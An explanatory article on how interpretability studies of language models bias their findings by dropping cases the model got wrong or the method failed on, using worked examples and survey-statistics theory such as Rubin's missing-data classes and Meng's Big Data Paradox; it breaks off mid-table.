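# Selection bias in interpretability studies that drop failed cases

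## How interpretability studies come to leave cases out

Selection bias arises when the cases in an analysis differ systematically from the cases that the conclusion is about. For example, a survey of people at a gym will overestimate how much the town exercises. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out how AI models produce their outputs, run a similar risk. Many interpretability studies drop a large share of their inputs before the main analysis, usually because the model answered them wrongly or the researchers' method did not work on them.

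Most of this research concerns language models, which take in text (the prompt) and predict what comes next. The model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. At the end, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and usually outputs the word with the highest score. Researchers can read all of these numbers and overwrite them in the middle of a run, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers do.

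### The methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. To find out whether a layer carries information about sentence length, they run the model on thousands of sentences, save the activations at that layer, and train the probe to predict the length from those activations alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes sentence length among the properties that early probing studies looked for. A successful probe shows that the layer carries the information, but not that the model uses it.

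In activation patching, researchers test whether a model uses part of its internal activity by replacing that part with activity from another input and checking whether the output changes. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gives the example prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the correct next word and "Milan" as the comparison. Adding noise to the model's internal activity reduces the lead of "Virginia" over "Milan". The researcher then restores one component's activity from the run without noise. If the lead returns, that component carries something the answer depends on.

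Patching results often take the form of a fraction. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, patch from a target prompt into a source prompt and compute

$$e = \frac{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{target}}}$$

Here *d* is the score of the source prompt's answer minus the score of the target prompt's answer. The three values of *d* are for the untouched source prompt, the patched source prompt and the target prompt. If *e* is 0, the patch did not change *d*, and if *e* is 1, it moved *d* all the way to the target prompt's value. When the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes in the numerator can change *e* greatly.

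A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of how the model does a task. In the classic task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be Mary. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hand-built circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Researchers test a circuit by letting it run normally while overwriting activity outside it with averages over many prompts or values from a different prompt. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, counts a circuit as successful when the overwriting barely changes the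 model's predictions.

An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features influenced which others on a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the model with a network whose units are easier to read, then trace the influences to the answer. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph might show a Dallas feature feeding a Texas feature, which feeds the answer Austin, but some prompts don't yield a readable graph.

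A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that pushes its output toward a concept. Mack and colleagues build one for a concept such as "war" by running the model on texts with and without it, averaging the activity of the model's internal features over each set, and keeping the features with the largest difference. They then add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations of an ordinary model as it writes. If the method works, a story about business starts to turn to the topic of war.

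Other tools produce generated explanations, in which a language model describes in writing why a model behaved as it did. For instance, the explanation might be that the model recommended the train because the user had mentioned a fear of flying. A researcher can check this by deleting the mention of that fear from the prompt and running the model again.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how far this text reflects what produced the answer. A common test is to change one step and see whether the answer changes. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) runs a version of this test on arithmetic problems. Suppose the reasoning goes 3 + 4 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14, and the researcher changes the 7 to an 8. A model that relies on the written steps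 should now answer 16. If it still answers 14, either it did not rely on those steps or it detected the change and corrected it.

### From 1,000 prompts to 300

All of these methods produce numbers about some set of inputs. The target population is the full set of inputs that a claim about the model should cover. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, including the population it is measured on. A filter is the rule for which inputs stay in the analysis, and the retention rate is the share of inputs that pass.

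In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know how a language model recalls the locations of famous buildings, so it writes 1,000 prompts of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model names the wrong city on 300 of them, and the team sets those aside. The team tries activation patching on the other 700 and drops 200 on which no patch shifts the answer's score by more than its chosen threshold. It then uses an explanation tool to describe what the patched components do on the remaining 500 prompts. In 100 cases the tool returns nothing, or text that breaks off halfway, and the team drops those too. Finally, a researcher reads the remaining 400 explanations and discards 100 as too vague to be useful, such as "this component responds to places".

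| Filter | Prompts left | Retention at this step | Retention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| The patch had a large enough effect | 500 | 71% | 50% |
| The tool produced an output | 400 | 80% | 40% |
| A researcher found the output informative | 300 | 75% | 30% |

No single step looks harsh. Each one keeps at least 70% of what reaches it, and together they lose 70% of the data.

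Now suppose that 270 of the 300 explanations describe the same mechanism, in which the model retrieves the country before the city. The team reports that the model works this way 90% of the time. Its target population was prompts about famous buildings, but the 90% is the share among only those prompts where the model is right, patching has an effect, the tool returns text and a reader finds the text useful. The share among all prompts about famous buildings could differ.

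### Model errors and method failures

The correctness filter removes model errors, inputs where the model under study gives the wrong answer. The filters on effect size, tool output and informativeness remove method failures, inputs where the interpretability method gives no usable result, whether or not the model was right. Dropping model errors narrows a claim to the model's successes, which is at least a category that people outside the laboratory care about. When a study drops method failures, its claim covers only inputs that the researchers' tool can handle, and users can't tell whether their prompts are among them.

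The order of the filters can also hide method failures. In the invented study, nobody tried patching on the 300 model errors, so the team cannot tell how many of them would also have been method failures.

Interpretability studies routinely filter out cases that the model gets wrong. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, describe keeping only the successes as "standard practice". They look for the circuit that separates living agents from inanimate causes, using pairs of sentence openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by a thing. A model passes on a pair only if it prefers the right kind of continuation for both openings. Of 20,000 pairs, 16,305 passed a plausibility check. Removing another 6,773 whose key words did not fit into single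 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads, left 9,532. GPT-2 Small passed on 4,721 of these, which is 24% of the original 20,000. A further filter kept only the pairs on which the model's preference was strong enough.

The plausibility and token cuts fall outside the four filters in the table because they depend on the wording of the prompt, and a team can apply them before the model under study has answered anything. Patching often requires such cuts because the two runs have to line up position by position. For the same reason, *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take in both speech and text, discards synthetic audio clips whose token lengths do not match. A correctness filter depends on the model's own answers, so two models can end up with different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) acknowledges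 that its filter leaves a different subset of facts for each of its four models.

Finally, Punzo and colleagues filter pairs by effect size, keeping only those whose two openings differ by more than 0.5 on the study's score. Their stated aim is high confidence. The rule also has a decent technical reason, because the same difference is the denominator of their faithfulness fraction, which would be unstable if the difference were close to zero.

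*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) filters on effect for a different purpose. It keeps only examples where truncating the chain of thought or planting errors in it makes the model perform significantly worse, on the grounds that reasoning the model does not use does little to explain its decisions. This filter is reasonable for studying what useful reasoning contains, but it would predetermine the result of a study of how often models use their reasoning. "Method failure" is also a slightly unfair name for the excluded cases, because when damage to the reasoning changes nothing, the test may have worked properly and found no effect.

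Tool-output filters are more routine. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) removes replies that give an invalid answer, are too short, or lack the rationale the prompt asked for. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning faithfulness, drops empty and truncated responses. It also applies an effect filter, which drops pairs where the reasoning that researchers inserted takes the same position as the model's own. It helpfully tabulates the discards by reason for each model, but it checks the reasons in a fixed order, so a response with two defects is counted only under the one checked first.

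The informativeness filter can exclude the most cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations that predict an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Its main evaluation keeps only claims that name a concrete mechanism, reproduce, and involve a single change. This leaves 1,294 of 4,433 claims (29%) for Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT and 27% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model. The concreteness requirement removes the most, excluding between a third and two-thirds of the claims by itself. The study also reran its evaluations without any of the filters, which too few studies do.

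### A correctness filter in numbers

Mack and colleagues' study shows how much one rule can vary from task to task. It introduces the ParityTransformer, a language model designed to pass some of its internal activity through a small number of active features, which the researchers hope people can read. They test how much control those features give by editing a few of them and counting how often the model's answer flips from the one that fits the source prompt to the one that fits the target prompt. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, gendered pronouns ("The nurse said that", followed by *he* or *she*), and a greater-than task ("The war lasted from 1743 to 17", which calls for a later year).

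The filter keeps a pair only if the model answers the source prompt as expected before any edit. It typically keeps 90–98% of pairs on the Mary-and-John and pronoun tasks. On the greater-than task, which is much harder for the model, it keeps 57–77%.

Each run is left with 17 to 23 greater-than pairs, which implies a starting set of about 30. With 20 pairs, a single flipped answer moves the success rate by five percentage points. The Mary-and-John comparison starts from 200 pairs. A reader who saw only the success rates for the three tasks could not tell that one of them was based on so few pairs.

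The stated reason for the filter is to keep out noise from predictions that were already wrong. This reasoning is sound, because an edit counts as a success if the target answer outscores the source answer afterwards. If the target answer was already ahead, the pair would count as a success without any edit.

Patching studies usually justify dropping failed cases on the grounds that a patch cannot restore an answer the model never gave. *PRISM Edit* (2026), on updating facts that change over time, makes this argument explicitly and keeps only the 533 records on which the unedited model is right. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) applies the same reasoning to medical multiple-choice questions. It flattens the fine structure of one neuron's output weights and measures how far the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option falls. The correct option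 has no lead to lose when the model answers wrongly, so the study uses only correctly answered questions for this measure. It uses the full set to measure accuracy.

The argument for excluding a model's errors is sound when a study measures how well a circuit recovers the correct answer, because that measurement makes no sense if the model answered incorrectly. But a study can instead measure how well the circuit recovers whatever answer the model gave. Zhang and colleagues define agreement this way, checking whether a circuit picks the same answer as the full model, right or wrong.

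Researchers can also patch failures directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word and tracks that word's probability, which can be measured whether or not the model obeys. The experiment patches late-layer activity from a run without the instruction into a run with the instruction. The patch raised the forbidden word's probability by as much as 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed, and lowered it by as much as 0.15 in cases where it had disobeyed. The decrease would not have appeared if the experiment had included only cases where the model obeyed.

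## When leaving cases out changes the answer

Dropping inputs biases a result when the inputs that pass the filter differ from the rest in what the team is measuring. The selection gap is the result on the retained inputs minus the result on the target population. If a team instead keeps 300 of its 1,000 prompts at random, its margin of error widens, but its average will still be about right.

### Deriving the gap

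Suppose a team writes 200 prompts and a filter keeps 120 of them. The mechanism the team is studying shows up on 90 of those 120. The team then checks the 80 dropped prompts and finds the mechanism on 20.

| | Mechanism shows up | It doesn't | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 90 | 30 | 120 | 75% |
| Dropped | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| All prompts | 110 | 90 | 200 | 55% |

The filtered answer is 75%, the full answer is 55%, and the selection gap is 20 percentage points.

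To get a general formula, give each prompt two numbers. *A* is 1 if the mechanism shows up on it and 0 if not. *C* is 1 if the filter keeps the prompt and 0 if not. Write *E* for the average over all the prompts, so that *E*[*A*] is the share with the mechanism (0.55) and *E*[*C*] is the retention rate (0.60), which is the same thing as *P*(*C* = 1). The product *AC* is 1 only when a prompt passes the filter and also shows the mechanism, so *E*[*AC*] is 90/200, or 0.45. The share among retained prompts is then *E*[*AC*] divided by *E*[*C*]. Subtracting *E*[*A*], the share among all prompts, and putting everything over the retention rate gives

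$$\text{gap} = \frac{E[AC] - E[C]\,E[A]}{P(C = 1)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here, the covariance is the share of prompts that both show the mechanism and are retained, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. The expected share is 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% and the actual share is 45%, so the covariance is 0.12. Dividing it by the retention rate, 0.60, gives the 20 points.

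Pan and Pan derive this formula for chain-of-thought tests, where *C* marks a correct answer, but the algebra works for any filter, regardless of why the filter and the mechanism are related. The formula applies only if *A* has a value on every prompt, including the dropped ones.

Survey statisticians have a version that is easier to calculate in your head. People who don't answer a survey are its dropped cases, and Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, write the error as the share of people missing times the difference in averages between those who answered and those who didn't. For the 200 prompts, that is 40% × (75% − 25%) = 20 points. In their example, the people who answered had spent an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter. If 5% of the sample is missing and spent an average of $228, the survey average is only $1.35 too low. If 40% is missing and spent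 an average of $501, the survey average is $120, or 37%, below the true average.

### How big it gets, and in which direction

The gap is zero when the covariance is zero, meaning the mechanism is equally common among retained and dropped prompts. This is always true if the filter drops nothing, or if the mechanism appears on every prompt or on none. It can also be true when the filter drops many prompts. If the mechanism had appeared on 60 of the 80 dropped prompts, its rate would have been 75% in both groups, and losing 40% of the data would have made the estimate less precise without biasing it.

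The gap is negative when the mechanism is more common among the dropped prompts, as expected when the mechanism causes mistakes and the filter keeps correct answers. Suppose the team is studying whether a model doing arithmetic copies the last number in the problem instead of calculating. It might find copying on 6 of the 120 problems the model got right and on 60 of the 80 it got wrong. The filtered figure is then 5%, the true figure is 33%, and the gap is −28 points. Pan and Pan prove a rule of this kind for an idealised model whose answer responds to edits in its reasoning only when it relies on that reasoning. The correctness filter inflates measured reliance if relying on the reasoning makes a right answer more likely, and deflates it if less likely.

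Dropping prompts can change the measured share that show a mechanism by at most one minus the retention rate. A filter that keeps 60% of prompts can therefore inflate the share by at most 40 points, which happens when every retained prompt shows the mechanism and no dropped prompt does. In the reverse case, it deflates the share by 40 points. Pan and Pan describe a hypothetical model that reaches this limit because it is right exactly when it relies on its written reasoning, but the gaps they measured in real models were far smaller.

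Once the team knows the result on the retained prompts, the range narrows. With 75% on the retained prompts, the full share could be as low as 45%, if none of the dropped prompts show the mechanism, or as high as 85%, if all of them do. The study of famous buildings kept 300 of 1,000 prompts and found the same mechanism on 270 of them, for a headline figure of 90%, but the full share could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. These limits apply only to shares. If the team averages something with no upper limit, such as the size of a patching effect, the formula still holds, but the gap can be arbitrarily large.

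More data doesn't help. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed this in 2018 by rewriting the same error as a product of three terms, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) labels data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty:

$$\text{gap} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N - n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs in the target population, *n* is the number retained, σ is the standard deviation of the result over the population, and ρ is the correlation between the result and being retained. For the 200 prompts, the terms are about 0.49, 0.82 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.20. If the team wrote 200,000 prompts and applied the same filter, and the proportions stayed the same, all three terms would stay the same and the gap would still be 20 points. The usual margin of error around the 75% would shrink from about 8 points to a quarter of a point. Meng calls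 this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in an answer that is still wrong.

The retention rate alone is also a poor guide to how much bias a filter causes. Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, describes a reanalysis of 955 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 survey studies. The correlation between a survey's response rate and the relative size of its bias was only −0.19. Differences between surveys accounted for 21 to 40% of the variation in bias, so most of the variation was between questions in the same survey, where the same people were missing. Tourangeau notes that bias is a property of an estimate, not of a survey. The same should be true of filters. A single correctness filter could have no effect on a finding about which layer holds a fact but badly distort a finding about how often the model uses that fact.

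### Four kinds of claim

Whether the omitted cases matter depends on what the study claims. The weakest claim is that a mechanism exists on some inputs. Filtering barely weakens the support for this claim, because 90 good cases are enough to establish it whatever happens on the other 110 prompts. The exception is when a study selects cases using the same noisy measurement it presents as evidence. If a patching test gives a false alarm on 2% of prompts, a team that tries 1,000 prompts and keeps those with a large effect will have about 20 apparent examples of a mechanism that isn't there. Repeating the patch on fresh variants of those prompts would reveal the false alarms.

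Most researchers want to go further and claim that the model usually does the task with this mechanism. That claim depends on the mechanism's share of all prompts, so the selection gap directly affects it. In the 200-prompt example, "usually" is still correct, because the share is 55%. If the mechanism had been missing from all 80 dropped prompts, the share would have been 45% and the claim false, even though the results on the 120 retained prompts would have been the same.

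When studies drop failed cases, a claim that one model has more of a mechanism than another can be wrong even if both models went through the same filter, because the errors don't necessarily cancel. Groves and Couper find that survey analysts who compare two groups also hope for such errors to cancel, and show that this requires the missing share times the difference between present and missing cases to be equal in both groups. These products generally aren't equal when one group answers the survey much more often than the other.

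Two language models of different ability are such a pair of groups. Suppose a second, more accurate model takes the same 200 prompts and passes the filter on 180. The mechanism appears on 117 of those (65%) and on 5 of the 20 dropped prompts (25%, the same rate as for the first model's dropped prompts). The mechanism is then more common in the first model on filtered data, 75% to 65%, but more common in the second model on all prompts, 61% to 55%. Comparing the models only on prompts that both get right would at least use the same prompts for each, but those will tend to be the easy ones.

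Pan and Pan produce a bigger reversal in a simulation. One simulated model relies on its written reasoning 45% of the time and the other 70%. After the correctness filter, the figures are 50% and 31%. The reversal depends on assuming that relying on the reasoning almost never gives a right answer unless the model also has a shortcut available. That is pretty extreme, and they detected no shortcut use in their main experiments on real models. The simulation shows that a filter can reverse a ranking, but it does not show that this has happened to any published ranking.

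Claims that a mechanism is absent are the most vulnerable to filtering. If the team finds the mechanism on none of the 120 retained prompts, it could still be present on all 80 dropped ones, which are 40% of the total. The risk is greatest for mechanisms that cause errors, because a correctness filter removes the prompts where they have the most effect. A team that looked for the number-copying habit only in correct answers would find it in 5% of them and might well dismiss it as noise.

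### The best case for filtering

Patching studies such as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) keep only correct answers for a technical reason, but there is also a more ambitious defence, on which the dropped cases were never relevant in the first place:

1. A mechanism for a task exists only where the model performs the task.
2. A correct answer marks performance of the task.
3. So a filter that keeps the correct answers loses nothing about the mechanism.

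The philosophy of science offers some support for studying the cases where a model succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, goes further and argues that, in one common sense of the word, mechanisms serve functions. The heart is then a mechanism for circulating blood but not for heart disease, which occurs when that mechanism breaks down. Garson also argues that because a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, it is efficient to work out first how it goes right and then explain diseases as breakdowns. By the same reasoning, interpretability researchers should start with the model's successes.

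But Garson's account also undermines the premise. If mechanisms can break, something can be a mechanism for a job it can't do. Garson's example is a toilet with a corroded plug, which is still a mechanism for disposing of waste. Garson doesn't suggest ignoring the failures either. Researchers have to look at diseased organs to find out which part broke, and neuroscientists have been learning about healthy brains from damaged ones since the nineteenth century.

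The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a minimal definition of mechanism, now accepted by many philosophers, that doesn't require a mechanism to serve a function or work regularly. In interpretability, as Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers define the task by choosing the prompts, the rule for which answer counts as correct, and the measure of success. Nothing inside the model determines whether the phenomenon should be described as "the model names the right person" or "the model picks one of the two names". Errors fall outside the first description but are part of the second, so under the second the mechanism has to account for them too.

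The premise about correct answers has a different problem, because a model can be right without performing the task, most simply by a lucky guess. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on about half of those, so it scores about 80%, and about a quarter of the correct answers that pass the filter are guesses. With four options, about one in seven of them are guesses.

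Shortcuts are harder to spot than guesses because they can give the right answer every time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could get the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences. Those models weren't comparing sentences, yet a correctness filter would keep their answers. Pan and Pan illustrate the same problem with two rules for an arithmetic task. One recalculates the answer from the steps, and the other copies a cue planted in the prompt. Both are right at first, but when a researcher edits a step and leaves the cue alone, only the recalculating rule gives the new correct answer.

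When a model reaches some correct answers by guessing or using a shortcut, those cases stay in the retained set, and the team averages over several mechanisms while thinking it is averaging over one. The filter also discards useful cases, but only if the model sometimes runs the mechanism being studied and still gets the answer wrong.

Such cases seem to exist. *CoRect* (2026) tracks how highly a language model ranks the correct answer at each layer. Asked how many episodes there were in one season of a television show, the model strongly favoured the reference answer, 111, in its middle layers and then output 5. In over 56% of the errors, the correct answer surfaced inside the model but was not the final output. It faded in the later layers in 154 cases and lasted until the final layer in another 128. A high rank in the middle layers does not prove that the usual recall mechanism produced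 it, and *CoRect* notes that some of these changes may be legitimate reasoning. Still, the natural reading is that many of these errors involve successful recall that something else outweighed.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) more directly compares the circuits behind correct and incorrect answers, in a model whose answer depends on the format of the prompt. At a coarse level of analysis, the two circuits shared all of their main connections, but individual neurons fired at different strengths. One neuron was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the incorrect one. If the same circuit produces both kinds of answer, the wrong answers are also evidence about how that circuit works.

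A success filter is especially awkward in a study of how a mechanism gets overridden. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates why models miscount letters and, as its title suggests, concerns information that early layers encode and late layers suppress. Its patching experiment pairs each clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different word or target letter. It keeps a pair only if the clean prompt's score is above zero and exceeds the corrupted prompt's score by more than 0.5. If a score above zero means that the model favors the correct count, the patching results exclude the pairs where suppression was strong enough to make the model miscount on the clean prompt.

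### Defining the subject or losing data about it

If both premises are true and wrong answers never involve the mechanism, then the mechanism is absent from every prompt that the correctness filter drops. In the 200-prompt example, the share over all prompts would be 90 out of 200, or 45%, which is 30 points below the retained share of 75%. The defence therefore implies the largest gap possible for that retained share. It can work only by changing the target population from all the prompts to the ones the model gets right.

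That change is legitimate if the researchers make it openly. The claim "When the model names the right city, it usually retrieves the country first" is only about successes, so the prompts kept by the correctness filter are the target population and the selection gap is zero. "The model usually retrieves the country first" also covers errors, so for this claim the same filter discards evidence. The problem is that a paper can easily state the condition in its methods section and omit it from the abstract.

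An explanation that covers only a model's correct answers has limited practical use, even when the study states that restriction. Someone who asks a model a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell whether the explanation applies to the response they get. Filters on wording don't have this problem, since anyone can check the wording of a prompt.

The defence also doesn't justify dropping cases where the method failed. A patch with no effect or an explanation that breaks off halfway doesn't show that the model failed at the task. The famous-buildings study dropped 700 prompts, but the model got only 300 of them wrong. It answered the other 400 correctly, so by the defence's standard the mechanism should have been present.

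Some measurements, such as how much of the correct answer's lead a patch restored, are undefined when the model answers incorrectly, so dropping those cases hides no values. Where a measurement is defined, researchers have to take it on the dropped prompts too, because the retained prompts can't show how far the filtered result is from the unfiltered one. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this point about Meng's correlation between the result and being retained. The retention indicator *C* is always 1 among retained cases, so the correlation can't be computed from them alone.

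## The different ways a result can be missing

A team that can't measure the prompts it dropped has to reason about them, and how well it can do that depends on why the results are missing. The remaining results are probably representative if a server crash deleted some of the runs, but they aren't if the tool failed because of the mechanism the team is studying.

### Rubin's classification

Statisticians sort missing results into three categories, which can be defined using three variables. As in the 200-prompt example, *A* is 1 if the mechanism shows up on a prompt, and *C* is 1 if the prompt's result reaches the analysis. The third variable, *X*, stands for the facts the team has recorded about every prompt, such as its length and topic.

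If every prompt has the same chance of keeping its result, the results are missing completely at random:

$$P(C = 1 \mid A, X) = P(C = 1)$$

The server crash is an example, provided that it hit prompts regardless of their content.

If the chance varies from prompt to prompt but depends only on the recorded facts, the results are missing at random:

$$P(C = 1 \mid A, X) = P(C = 1 \mid X)$$

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the missing results can follow a strong pattern. Suppose an attribution-graph tool often runs out of memory on long prompts, but among prompts of the same length, its failures are unrelated to the mechanism. Length then explains the whole relationship between *A* and *C*, and the team knows the length of every prompt.

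If the chance still depends on *A* after the team accounts for *X*, the results are missing not at random. Suppose the team wants to know how often a model's answer comes from a handful of strong features instead of hundreds of weak ones. If the tool returns a graph only when there are a handful, every graph the team sees will show a handful, even if such prompts are rare.

The textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits this classification to the statistician Donald Rubin. His 1976 paper, *Inference and Missing Data*, used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random", but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that it never mentions "missing completely at random". Results are now called "missing completely at random" when they meet both of Rubin's conditions.

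Rubin wanted to know when an analyst can ignore the process that made results go missing. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, which fit a probability model to the data, this is safe if the results are missing at random and the parameters of the missing-data process are distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Ignoring the process does not mean averaging whatever is left, though. Here are some invented results for the tool that struggles with long prompts:

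| | Prompts | Tool worked | Mechanism found | Share of retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Long | 100 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 84 | 70% |

Short prompts make up half of the target population but three-quarters of the retained set. If the failures are random among prompts of the same length, the mechanism's share is about 80% for all short prompts and 40% for all long ones, which averages to 60%. An analysis that accounts for length can reach the 60% figure without a theory of why the tool fails, but the plain average over the retained prompts, 70%, is wrong. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may misread ignorability as general permission to forget that some of the data are missing.

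The table can't show whether the failures are random among prompts of the same length. It would be the same whether the mechanism were present on all 80 missing prompts or none, so the overall share could be anything from 42% to 82%. The course notes *Missing data lecture 12* give the example of a survey that asks people how many cigarettes they smoked in the last month. Heavy smokers may be less willing to answer, and the replies can't show how many people didn't answer for that reason. According to the notes, no amount of data can settle this except in a few special classes of models. Those exceptions, such as Heckman's selection model, rely on extra assumptions.

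Results dropped by a correctness filter are technically missing at random, because the team knows whether the model was right on every prompt, and correctness alone determines which prompts stay. This doesn't help the team fill the gap, because it has no results from wrong answers. Similarly, a team whose tool failed on every long prompt would know why those results were missing, but it would still have no results for long prompts.

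### Discarded, unobserved and undefined results

Rubin's classification assumes that each missing result has a value the analyst can't see. In interpretability studies, the team can often obtain that value, and sometimes no value exists.

The famous-buildings study lost 700 of its 1,000 prompts, and most of those losses were avoidable. The team could have run patching on the 300 prompts the model got wrong, and it already had results for the 200 prompts with small effects. Both groups are discarded results. The remedy is to run the missing experiments and include the existing results, and no statistical correction is a good substitute.

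On another 100 prompts, the explanation tool returned nothing usable. The model used some mechanism to produce its answer, but the team couldn't observe which one. Mostly the same is true of the 100 explanations that a researcher found too vague, because "this component responds to places" doesn't show whether the model retrieved the country first. For unobserved results, the team can run the tool again or try a different one. If that fails, the team has to make an assumption about the missing values, and Rubin's classification is useful for this.

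Whether a result counts as unobserved also depends on the estimand. If the team wants to know how often the tool produces a useful explanation, a blank output is an observed failure, and dropping it discards data.

Some results are missing because they are undefined, such as the fraction of the correct answer's lead that was restored when it never had a lead. A better tool can't recover such a result, and filling in a plausible number would be a mistake, because there is no true value. Researchers have to choose a different measure or restrict the claim to inputs where the measure makes sense.

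### The small-denominator problem

Patching scores become unreliable well before they become undefined. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* pairs a clean prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted one such as "The number of a's in ada is". It scores each run by Δ, the logit of the clean prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. The experiment then copies activity from the clean run into the corrupted run and scores the patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restores:

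$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rise in } \Delta \text{ caused by the patch}}{\Delta \text{ on the clean run} - \Delta \text{ on the corrupted run}}$$

Take a patch that always raises Δ by 0.2, which is a small amount, and change only the denominator:

| Clean minus corrupted | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 200% |
| 0.01 | 2,000% |
| 0 | undefined |
| −0.1 | −200% |

The patch does the same thing in every row, yet the score ranges from negligible to absurd and then changes sign.

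One such pair can distort an average. Suppose a team has ten pairs, nine with a denominator of 4 and one with a denominator of 0.1. If the nine each score 5% and the other scores 200%, the average is 24.5%. The character-counting study's method would distort the average even more, because it weights each score by its own absolute value to stop near-zero scores from diluting strong effects. The same ten scores would then average 164%.

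The study's requirement that the denominator exceed 0.5 is a sensible guard against this, since it caps the score of the 0.2 patch at 40%. But it also excludes prompts with small denominators, where changing the word or the letter barely affected the model's preference for the clean prompt's answer. The model may well not be counting letters at all on those prompts, and a claim about how it handles counting tasks ought to cover them.

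A team can often avoid the problem without dropping any cases. The increase of 0.2 is well defined for every pair, so the team can report it directly. The team can also sum the numerators and denominators separately, then divide the totals. For the ten pairs, that gives 2 divided by 36.1, or about 5.5%, and the one bad pair has almost no influence.

The study also requires Δ to be above zero on the clean prompt, but the formula works without this condition. If Δ is −1 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and −2.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference, even though the wrong answers stayed ahead throughout. Dropping a pair that fails only this condition therefore discards a result that can be calculated, whereas a pair with a denominator of zero has an undefined result.

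This second condition is close to a correctness filter but looser. It never removes a correct answer, because Δ is positive whenever the correct count has the highest logit, but it does keep some wrong answers. For example, if the correct count has a logit of 5 and the two wrong counts have 6 and 1, Δ is 1.5 even though the model answers wrongly.

The condition could still skew the sample considerably. The prompts were split evenly between counts of 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, so most of their correct answers must come from prompts where the count was 1. A filter that favours correct answers probably over-represents those prompts, and patching them might explain why the model says "1" rather than explain how it counts.

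### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians have dealt with undefined results for decades. If a trial measures patients' quality of life after two years, some patients will have died by then, which statisticians call truncation by death. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in which people tried to treat the dead patients' scores as missing data. Rubin objects that these scores are "not missing; they are undefined". The same problem comes up when an educational programme aims to raise final test scores and some students drop out before the test, or when a job-training programme aims to raise wages and some people have no job.

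The obvious fix is to compare the treated survivors with the untreated survivors. Rubin shows how badly this can go wrong with an invented population, deliberately extreme, in which the treatment decides who lives:

| Group | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | undefined |
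| Survive only if untreated | 20% | undefined | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | undefined | undefined |

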